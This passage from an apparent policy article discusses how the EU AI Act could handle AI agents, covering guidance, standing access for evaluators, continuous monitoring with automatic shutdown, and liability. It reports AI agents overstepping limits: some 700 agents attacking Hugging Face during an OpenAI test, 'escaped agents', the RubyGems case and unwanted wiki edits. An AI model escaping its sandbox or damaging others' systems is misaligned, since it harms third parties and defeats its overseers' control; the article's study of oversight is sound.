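Guidance would also help with classification. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The Act was not yet final then, so the share may be lower now.

The Commission is sometimes slow to write guidance, and its guidelines on high-risk systems are overdue. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil-society groups advise the Commission, discussed agents on 16 November, but only as one possible subject for future work.

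Guidance also can't create duties for companies that have none. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another approach in California and New York, where the heaviest duties depend on the developer's characteristics rather than on a particular model or system. Such a rule could cover a large laboratory's unreleased models without a dispute over when they reached the market, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it may miss a highly capable agent from a small company.

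### Standing access for evaluators

With standing access, outside evaluators would have accounts, security arrangements and a place to work before a new model was ready. They would not have to negotiate access after an incident, and the AI Office might not have to wait months for access to the next model like Mythos. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary has proposed involving external evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.

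The Russian news site Nakanune.ru reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days after training so that others can check a new model's safety. It also reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model. A pause would give evaluators time they now lack, but only if they could start at once. If access took as long as it did for Mythos, they might spend the whole pause waiting.

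The AI Office would struggle to provide enough evaluators itself. If 15 companies had models with systemic risk, its 36 evaluators would average 2.4 per company. By comparison, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face during a single test at OpenAI. Independent experts could do part of the work, as the 2024 text of Article 92 allows. A legal right of access would be better than a voluntary arrangement, because evaluators who enter a laboratory only at its invitation may be cautious about criticising it, but neither form of access would overcome an American export order.

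### Continuous monitoring

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act relies mostly on reports written before a product reaches the market, while many of an agent's risks appear only once people use it. They would rely less on one-off reports and more on continuous monitoring of how agents behave. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already have to provide. This could reveal, for example, that agents from three companies had found the same weakness in a popular tool.

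If the AI Office tried to watch agents directly, the volume would overwhelm it. A laboratory that made a million test runs a day and sent the Office an alert for one in 10,000 would send 100 alerts a day. If each took half an hour to check, that one company would occupy six or seven officials full-time. An official who noticed an attack would still have to call the laboratory and ask it to stop the agents.

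It makes more sense to require the laboratory to monitor its agents continuously and stop them automatically, while the AI Office checks samples and tests whether the alarms work. An agent can then be stopped without waiting for the regulator. This arrangement also depends on people being able to understand what the agent is doing, which may become harder if the reports that the Commission asked about in November are accurate. Gardhouse and colleagues say that better drafting won't solve the monitoring problem unless regulators also get the staff and infrastructure.

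### Liability

Liability rules would let victims act without waiting for a regulator. The EU planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm but shelved them, according to The New Indian Express. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told AFP that if a provider sells a model that then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

A general liability rule would have an important advantage over the AI Act because it could apply to any agent that damages somebody else's system, even if the agent was not high-risk or its developer had not released the model. A company that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to build a better sandbox even where the Act required nothing.

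The existing legal routes are narrower. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act itself gives citizens no right to sue, though they can sue under other EU laws that protect their rights. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says people can enforce the new ban on intimate images directly in court, but that ban doesn't concern escaped agents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software but compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face can't use it to recover the cost of repairing its servers.

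Victims also have to know whom to sue, and in the RubyGems case that took four months to emerge. A duty to preserve logs and disclose them to victims would help. Court cases still take years and require a loss worth claiming. The volunteers who run a small wiki are unlikely to sue an AI company over a few thousand unwanted edits.
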